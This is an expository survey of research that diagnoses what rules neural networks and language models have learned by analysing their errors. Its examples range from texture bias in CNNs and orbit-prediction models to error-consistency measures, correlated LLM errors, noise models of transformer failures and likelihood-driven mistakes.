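Designers can also vary the training examples and keep the test item the same. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A learner sees a green diamond labelled "dax" and a purple circle labelled "fep", and must then name a green circle. The green circle is a dax if names depend on colour and a fep if they depend on shape. Both rules fit the examples, so the answer shows only which feature the learner prefers.

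If a purple diamond is added and also named "fep", shape no longer predicts the name, because one diamond is a dax and the other is a fep, but colour still fits all three examples. A learner that looks for the simplest rule should therefore call the green circle a dax, while one that goes by overall resemblance has no reason to, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps.

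A wrong answer here might just mean that the learner can't classify green circles. So Dasgupta and colleagues also train learners on the two diamonds alone. Both kinds of learner should then answer "dax", since the circle has the same colour as the green diamond and nothing in common with the purple one. They subtract accuracy after the three examples from accuracy after the two diamonds. A pure rule-follower should score 0, and the more a learner depends on resemblance, the higher it should score.

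In a simple version of the task, neural networks scored between a model built to follow rules and one built to compare examples, and larger networks relied more on resemblance. Across their experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues describe standard networks as guided mainly by resemblance. This method is useful for the dispute over rules and analogy in language because it finds a case where the two give different answers. But it requires control over the training data, which is impractical for a large language model that someone else has trained.

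### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known test of this kind uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. The networks had learned to label photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. They might have recognised a cat by its shape, as many researchers assumed, or by the texture of its fur.

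A rival rule that uses small patches of an image instead of the object's shape works surprisingly well on ImageNet. A network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, still had the right label among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. The figure for the unrestricted network, ResNet-50, was 93 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. As a control, they started only from objects and textures that all four of their networks could recognise separately. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time and the network ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the same design on photographs repainted in the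 styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images rather than the network's design.

The percentage of shape answers doesn't show how often a network recognises either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score, 80 per cent shape, as one which recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The score also depends on which labels the network can give. When CNNs could give any ImageNet label, they named the shape for 4 per cent of the conflicting images and the texture for 21 per cent, on average, so the share of shape answers was 4/25, or 16 per cent. When they had to choose from a small set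 of labels, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent, and the share rose to 20/50, or 40 per cent.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. People agreed more about the shapes (0.73) than the textures (0.29), on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some people in the original study may have chosen the cat because they couldn't tell that the skin was an elephant's.

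### Preference is not reliance

A more basic limit is that a forced choice can show which cue a network prefers, but not whether the network relies on that cue. Suppose a network adds up the evidence for each label, and matching texture counts for 1.2 and matching shape for 1.0. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" scores 1.2 and "cat" scores 1.0, so the network answers "elephant". It chooses the texture label for every conflicting image, a texture preference of 100 per cent. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 1.0 and "elephant" scores 0, so the network still answers "cat" from shape alone.

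In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear, by using a 6 × 6 grid. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

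| What the researchers suppressed | People | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 92.5% |
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 64.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 96.9% |

ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. This is compatible with the finding that CNNs choose texture when it conflicts with shape, but it suggests that the finding doesn't show what CNNs use to recognise ordinary objects.

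But suppression has its own problem, because cutting an image into 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare equal amounts of damage. They used simple image measurements, designed by hand, to see how well the categories could still be told apart:

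damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which reduces texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. The paper concludes that the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

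The result may have reversed because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations, rather than because they matched the damage. They replaced the shuffled pieces with smooth warping, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. At the typical settings they tried first, before any matching, four of the five networks did worse with blurring than with warping. Ordinary blurring also removes some shape information. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it preserved 66 per cent of the shape information in an image, while their filter preserved 80 per cent. So it is still unclear whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer may depend on how one removes each. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the alterations they used.

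### Good orbits, wrong forces

Sometimes the intended rule and its rival agree on nearly everything in the original task, so researchers have to set a new one. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A learner could predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse or by calculating the force, and accurate predictions would not show which.

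Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples. Those examples should have been enough if the network had learned Newton's law, but its predictions were poor.

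They also trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), which makes no physical sense. As a control, they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

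The errors are good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to new tasks, but they don't show what it had learned. Nobody had a rival rule that predicted the strange formulas, so they are better read as the result of fitting a formula to poor predictions than as rules the network followed.

In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues did have a rival rule to compare with the intended one. They trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the networks learned to predict legal next moves. The intended rule is to keep track of the whole board, and the rival is to track only enough of it to know which moves are legal. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, many of its boards were wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. On other new tasks, networks also tended to treat two different boards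 more alike if they allowed the same moves. The form of these errors points to the rival rule.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the original network failed with orbits. That network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn from the data which positions were near each other, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

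The network with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. So training on orbits alone may make a network more likely to learn Kepler's rule than Newton's, and a network that fails to give the right forces may have learned a very good rule for predicting orbits. However, Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and different networks, so their results don't show that Vafa and colleagues' network was fitting ellipses.

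### Tests written for people

Most tests of language models contain no rival rule. Many are exams written for people, and a high score is supposed to show that the model understands the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this inference is valid only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. An exam can be short because its writers know the usual misunderstandings and include questions that expose them, which the paper calls keystone questions. A model with a misunderstanding that no person has could answer all of them correctly. The paper calls such apparent understanding a "potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

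Together, the problems 63 − 29 and 60 − 29 separate correct subtraction from the three common bugs discussed earlier. They would not detect a program that adds two numbers when both end in the same digit and otherwise subtracts correctly. That program would get both problems right but answer 47 − 27 with 74. A teacher could reasonably ignore this rule when testing a child, because no child is known to follow it, but she would need some other reason to ignore it when testing a program.

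The paper reports that language models from 2025 that did well on standard tests had high rates of potemkins and showed signs of holding conflicting versions of the same concept. The rates may be different now. The paper's argument doesn't depend on them, but its condition that a model's misunderstandings match people's seems stricter than necessary. It's enough for each misunderstanding to lead to a wrong answer somewhere on the test. It's hard to know what those misunderstandings are, though, and a test-writer who has seen only children's mistakes has no particular reason to include 47 − 27.

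## What can be learned by sorting the errors a model happens to make?

A tester who doesn't know how a model misunderstands a subject can start with the mistakes the model has already made. In ordinary error analysis, a researcher collects a sample of wrong answers, sorts them into groups such as "long questions", and guesses what caused each group. The researcher should then test the guess, for example by shortening the long questions to see whether the model now gets them right. Unlike tests built around a stated rival rule, error analysis can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for.

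*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten language-software papers that analysed errors by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5 per cent of the total. A sample that small can miss a whole kind of error. If 2 per cent of errors are of a certain kind, a random sample of 50 has about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) of containing none of them.

The groups can also be vague. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built reading-comprehension systems to reproduce an earlier paper's group of answers with slightly wrong boundaries. The participants wrote exact definitions, and a program applied these to all the model's errors. One participant counted answers that were off by at most two words at each end, which covered 22.1 per cent of the errors. Another counted answers that mostly overlapped with the correct one, which covered 13.8 per cent. The broadest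 definition covered 45.2 per cent. Yet on average, the participants rated their confidence that they had matched the original group at 4.8 out of 5.

### Counting the correct answers too

A feature that is common among a model's errors suggests a weakness only if it is less common among the correct answers. Suppose a model gets 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of those 200 contain a negation. If 480 of the 800 questions it gets right also contain one, the proportion is 60 per cent in both groups, and the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The model then fails on 20 per cent of the questions with a negation (120 of 600) and 20 per cent of those without (80 of 400), so a negation doesn't help predict whether the model will get a question wrong. If only 240 of the questions it gets right contained a negation, the error rates would be 33 and 12.5 per cent, and it would be worth testing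 whether the model has trouble with negation.

Wu and colleagues studied BiDAF, a 2016 network that answers a question by picking out a phrase from a passage. Four of their ten participants suspected that it knew what type of answer to look for, such as a person, but was often misled by another phrase of the same type, called a distractor. When the question was who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. It made 192 such errors, 5.7 per cent of all its errors. But it was right on 80 per cent of all questions whose answer was a name, a date or something similar, and on 79 per cent of those where the passage contained a distractor. Participants who also looked at BiDAF's correct answers rejected or revised their idea.

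These two figures don't settle whether distractors matter, because the 80 per cent includes the questions with distractors. If nine out of ten of the questions had a distractor, BiDAF would have to answer about 89 per cent of the rest correctly to average 80 per cent, and distractors would matter a good deal. Comparing questions that have a distractor with questions that don't would be a better test.

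Wu and colleagues also tested the cause directly by replacing the wrongly chosen phrase with "#" in all 192 passages. BiDAF then gave the correct answer in 48 per cent of them. In 29 per cent it chose another wrong phrase, nearly always a different distractor, and in 23 per cent it still chose the same place in the passage. This suggests that distractors caused many of these errors, even if they don't make BiDAF much less accurate overall. However, a model usually has to choose another phrase when its first choice is replaced, and the correct answer may have been its second choice whatever caused the error. Replacing the chosen phrase in errors that don't involve a distractor would show how often the replacement alone leads BiDAF to the correct answer.

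### Letting a program find the groups

Sorting by hand is slow, and people tend to look for groups they already have in mind. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activity in the network's last layer before the answer, so a program can instead search for regions of that activity where the network often goes wrong. Someone still has to look at the inputs from such a region and decide what they have in common. The student teachers who played BUGGY found it easy to propose patterns that fitted only some of a pupil's errors, and people examining a network's errors could do the same.

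A program can also write the description. In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) used a program that learns from a model's right and wrong answers and produces short rules for predicting when the model will be wrong. They applied it to ViLBERT, which answers questions about photographs. One rule predicts that ViLBERT is likely to fail if the question starts with "what" and mentions a letter. It failed on 82.7 per cent of such questions, apparently because it couldn't read text in images. The program found 404 rules, but together they covered only 14.1 per cent of ViLBERT's errors. The rules also predict only when ViLBERT will fail, not what it will answer, so they are weaker evidence of a rule that ViLBERT has learned. Similarly, predicting that a child will get borrowing problems wrong is a weak test of whether the child has a particular bug.

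*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) came closer to describing the wrong answers. The researchers asked five language models for output that a program can check, such as code that has to compile. The checker separated valid from invalid samples and often reported what was wrong. A larger language model then read samples of both and wrote short filters, each meant to recognise one kind of invalid output. The researchers kept a filter only if it caught invalid samples and almost never rejected valid ones.

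For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they learned 20 filters for code in a language called MLIR. The three most active filters caught 51.7 per cent of the model's invalid samples. One filter, which matches only three operations that don't exist, including "torch.aten.softmax", caught 35 per cent. Real operations have names like "torch.aten.addmm", so the model may be adding a regular prefix to a familiar name, as a child adds -ed to "go".

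A filter that works for one model may fail for another. In MLIR, the filters learned for a model caught 69.4 per cent of its own invalid samples on average, but only 24.4 per cent of other models'. When the task was to summarize conversations without revealing private details, the figures were closer, at 83.4 and 68.1 per cent, because all the models tended to leak names.

A filter can also detect an error without describing its cause. One filter for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any program that begins with blank space. It works well because this model's answers that begin that way are nearly always empty. But Gemma3-12B often puts a blank line before a correct program, so the same filter would reject most of what it writes.

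The method needs many errors. Gemma's TypeScript programs were valid 95 per cent of the time, which left only 25 invalid samples, and the resulting filters caught 4 per cent of its errors. Common errors can also hide others. The first filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B cut one kind of syntax error from 260 programs in 500 to seven, but another kind then rose from 23 to 51. A researcher who sorted only the original errors would have underestimated the second kind.

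### Do two models fail on the same items?

Researchers can also compare the errors of different systems. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, reasoned that two systems which use the same method should tend to fail on the same items. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Two accurate systems will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the formula subtracts c_exp, the agreement we would expect by chance from systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

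c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose two networks label 1,000 images with accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of them. If both get the same 70 images wrong, they both get 770 right, so the observed agreement c_obs is 0.84 and κ is 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. These two cannot reach 1 because one makes twice as many errors as the other. Their highest possible κ is about 0.62, which occurs when the worse network also mislabels all 100 images that the better one does.

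Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two systems are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. They also warn that estimates of κ are noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, and many published differences between vision models could be due to chance.

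Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to images with conflicting shape and texture, such as the cat with elephant skin. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. It was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. On this evidence, CORnet-S works much more like an ordinary network than like a person. Klein and colleagues found that the general gap between people and networks remained after they accounted for the noise.

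But a high κ doesn't show that two systems follow the same rule. For example, two pupils might solve 58 − 23, 63 − 29, 60 − 29 and 437 − 284. One always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, and the other borrows without reducing the next column. Both get only 58 − 23 right, so their κ is 1, but they give the same wrong answer only to 437 − 284.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the answers themselves and the probability each model gives them. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. They average this over all the questions and correct for chance as before. They compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the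 more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

### A shared rule or shared training data?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions with four options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choices. On another set with more options, pairs from 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choices. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, as did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the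 questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

When two models make the same errors, the most likely explanation is sometimes a common origin. Kim, Garg and colleagues found two models from different companies that both got about 22 per cent of the questions wrong together, and gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of those. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two. But two models that had only learned similar rules would be unlikely to agree so closely, so a hidden connection or a mix-up in the records seems more plausible.

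Most shared errors are harder to interpret, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If three quarters of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and the rest are split evenly, two independent models that are both wrong will choose the same option with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 59 per cent. This is almost the same as the 60 per cent agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

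Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often models in general would agree on a wrong answer to each question. Some extra agreement remained, and it was about twice as high for the pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common as for the pairs whose writing had the fewest (0.167 and 0.086, on a scale like κ). The pairs with the most patterns in common seem to share something more than a tendency to choose the wrong answers that models in general choose. But if all 38 models had learned the same wrong rule, they would all tend to choose the same wrong answers, and the correction would remove the rule's effect.

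A pattern in shared errors may also have nothing to do with what the questions are about. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. It also depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

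Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, argues that shared errors come from shared training text. Fukui asked four language models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Their accuracies ranged from 74.5 to 81.5 per cent, so if their errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about five questions. In 75 of the 172 cases, the models answered that a script was used for religion, but Fukui's database classifies it as not religious. Fukui accepts that this classification is open to dispute.

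In the other 97 cases, the models wrongly answered yes 62 times and no 35 times. Fukui takes this as a sign that models wrongly attribute features to unfamiliar scripts. But the test compares these numbers with an even split. If the correct answer to 64 per cent of the questions was no, a model equally likely to get either kind of question wrong would produce the same imbalance. As with the negations, we need to know how common the feature is among all the questions.

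Even if the errors come from shared training text, the models may have learned a rule from it. VanLehn's pupils who always borrowed from the leftmost column had textbooks whose examples fitted that rule. The models could have memorized misleading statements about particular scripts, or they could have learned from better-known cases that unfamiliar scripts tend to be sacred and applied this to the rest. Asking about an invented script would help distinguish these two explanations, as "wug" did for plurals. If the models answered that the script was used for religion, they couldn't be repeating a memorized statement about it.

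### Training a network on another network's mistakes

Errors can contain a lot of information that no one has managed to sort. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, briefly trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, until it got 63.1 per cent of new photographs right. Wallace then replaced the labels on the 50,000 training photographs with the network's answers and threw out every photograph it had labelled correctly. That left 18,768 photographs, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these got 49.7 per cent of new photographs right, where guessing would get about 10 per cent.

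A network's mistakes can help train a new network because they come from the same rule as its correct answers. Suppose the original network labels anything on a green background as a frog and anything on a blue background as a ship. Its mistakes will include horses on grass labelled as frogs and aeroplanes in the sky labelled as ships. A new network trained on these mistakes can learn to associate green with frogs and blue with ships, and it will then label many real frogs and ships correctly.

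The photographs don't even need to come from the original task. Wallace used a network that reads handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels then read 91 per cent of handwritten digits correctly.

These results show that a network's errors carry information about what it has learned, but accuracy measures that information only indirectly. Wallace reports how often the new network gave the correct label. Checking how often the two networks make the same mistakes on new photographs would be a better test of whether the new network learned the original's rule.

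Some errors carry no such information. Wallace was commenting on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks on images altered to make another network give wrong answers and found that the new networks could still learn the original task. In the same discussion, Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) described a way to alter images so that they fool one network but not others, and new networks can't learn the task from those images.

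When a new network does learn the rule, it stores the rule in its own weights, which are no easier to read than the original network's. Ilyas and colleagues offered the link between green and frogs as an illustration in their reply, and nobody had found it by going through the 18,768 mistakes. A person who did go through them might notice that many of the objects mistaken for frogs were on grass. But she would probably miss a rule that depended on a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels, even if a network could learn it from the same photographs.

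## When does a repeated error show no rule?

A model that keeps getting long additions wrong may have learned a faulty rule for carrying. Or it may follow the correct rule but sometimes use the wrong digit, which is more likely in a longer problem. Its score falls as the numbers get longer in either case, so the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that many failures on long, repetitive tasks come from noise. When a transformer produces a token, it uses a process called attention to weight all the earlier tokens and combine information from them. Each step of an addition needs only one digit from each number and the carry, but the model also gives some weight to irrelevant digits. They assume that the resulting errors grow with the problem's length, and that the model produces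 a wrong token when the total error passes a threshold.

Their formula gives the probability that the total stays below the threshold for the whole task. It has two adjustable numbers: r, which measures how noisy the model is, and q, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the problem. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. If the model instead had the same independent chance of a slip at every step, an accuracy of 63 per cent at length 100 would imply about 80 per cent at length 50 and 40 per cent at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli report that independent slips don't fit the data well, because real models stay almost perfect for a while and then get worse quickly.

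Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on three models from 2025 and eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding and multiplying, and it fitted well in nearly every case. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models' reasoning collapses when this puzzle gets long enough. Raju and Netrapalli therefore gave the models a rule for finding which disk to move. The model writes the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk's place in order of size, starting with the smallest. Move 12 is 1100, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew,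 and the decline followed the formula.

The models didn't have to discover a strategy in this version, so a failure to discover one can't explain the collapse. But following a known procedure reliably is arguably part of reasoning too. The good fit is also weak evidence about what happens inside the models. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the error grows in proportion to length, but an alternative in which it grows with the square root of length fitted equally well on average. They preferred the first assumption because its values of q were easier to interpret.

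A faulty rule can also make accuracy fall as problems get longer. A child who writes N as the answer to 0−N gets about 91 per cent of two-column subtractions right. If we ignore the knock-on effects of borrowing, she would get about 0.91⁹, or 43 per cent, of ten-column problems right. But all her wrong digits would come from columns with a zero on top. Raju and Netrapalli marked each answer only as right or wrong, so their results don't show whether the wrong digits followed a pattern like this.

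Noise can also stay the same from one attempt to the next. In their account the error depends on the input, so a model could give the same wrong answer every time it is given a particular sum, and that answer would not help predict its answer to the next sum. Looking for a pattern across different problems is therefore safer than repeating one problem.

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. Their new prompt told the models to split each number into a list of digits, process the digits in a set way and write out each step. It avoided the word "addition", to discourage methods that the models had already learned. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy fitted the formula. This supports their suspicion, although writing out the steps may have affected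 Pro in other ways. The result also suggests that cases the noise model can't fit are good places to look for a rule, or for a switch between rules.

They also tried to reduce the noise directly. If models make errors by attending to the wrong digits, labeling each digit with its place should help. For multiplication, they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9. Flash usually did worse than Pro, but with this prompt it did better than Pro with an ordinary prompt. The result fits the noise explanation, but multiplying polynomials is also a different method that postpones the carrying, so the prompt might also have helped a model with a faulty rule for carrying.

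### Does the model give the same wrong answer each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from their average:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and measure error by squared distance. If a model answers B all 30 times, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is 1² + 1² = 2 and the variance is 0. If it answers B, C and D ten times each, its average is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The squared bias is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3, and the variance is 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3. The total error is 2 in both cases, because the model is always wrong. Hägele and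 colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the error that comes from variance.

| Thirty answers when A is right | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 30 times | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C and D ten times each | 4/3 | 2/3 | 33% |
| A 27 times, B three times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. All three errors are the same, yet error-incoherence is 90 per cent, because the calculation compares every answer with the average, including the correct ones. Whenever a model has only one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy on that question. A high value therefore doesn't show that the errors differ from each other. (Hägele and colleagues' main results use a formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar patterns with squared error.)

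Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, and *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion. But Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

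Longer reasoning may still not cause the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, larger ones made fewer errors. Their error-incoherence was lower on easy questions and tended to be higher on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

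Averaging several answers is a good way to find consistent errors. Averaging E independent answers reduces the variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves the bias unchanged, and o4-mini's answers followed this pattern. But bias doesn't explain why an error is consistent. A model that answers B 30 times may have a misconception or may simply prefer the letter B. Changing the order of the options, as Ali did, would distinguish these explanations.

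*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that this measure counts a rock as extremely coherent, along with a broken model that gives the same output for every input. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to compare outcomes. That seems right about the rock, but a multiple-choice test supplies an objective. A model that always answered B would have an error-incoherence of zero without having learned anything about the questions.

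Whether an error counts as consistent also depends on how we describe it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the real date is in autumn. The dates follow no obvious rule, but the model consistently gave a date when it should have declined to answer.

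### Falling back on a likely answer

A model that can't work out an answer may give one that is common in its training text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent of likely sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of unlikely ones. When asked to count 29 letters, it sometimes answered 30, a number that is more common in text.

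They also predicted particular wrong answers. They took ordinary sentences, changed one word to a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the result with the cipher. GPT-4 decoded "I will not give up even for a monument" as "I will not give up even for a moment". Both models they tested gave the likely sentence they had predicted more often than the correct one.

The likelihood ratio helps to explain how this could happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that "moment" is 1,000 times as likely as "monument" in this sentence before the model reads the coded word. The model decodes poorly, so the coded word favours "monument" by only 20 to 1. The odds are then 1,000/20, or 50 to 1, in favour of "moment", and the model has a 98 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer. If it decoded well enough to favour "monument" by 10,000 to 1, it would usually get the word right.

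GPT-4's errors with rarer ciphers fit this account. With a shift of ten places, its answers were often far from the correct ones and included famous lines such as "To be or not to be". With a shift of two, it sometimes added words about ciphers, apparently taken from the instructions. It decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as a sentence about decryption and a programming language. If GPT-4 had been using a wrong shift, it would usually have produced nonsense words and would have failed on likely and unlikely sentences alike.

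How common the task is also matters. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time and into reverse order 32 per cent of the time. Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse order in a large sample of web text. Ascending and descending numerical order appear about equally often in that sample, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82 per cent ascending and 80 per cent descending), which suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself.

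The effect was weaker in a model trained to reason before answering, but it didn't disappear. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It made acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9 and 100 per cent), but used far more tokens for the second letters. It sorted words about equally well in both orders, but did better with alphabetical order when every word in the list began with i. These models are now old, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current ones. But the o1 results show that an easy test can miss a tendency that harder items reveal.

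### What confidence is worth

Networks that classify images have a similar fallback. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often move towards a fixed answer, close to the best one it could give without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activity in the later layers, so the output depends more on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. The pattern appeared on eight datasets of images and text, but it didn't hold for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error.

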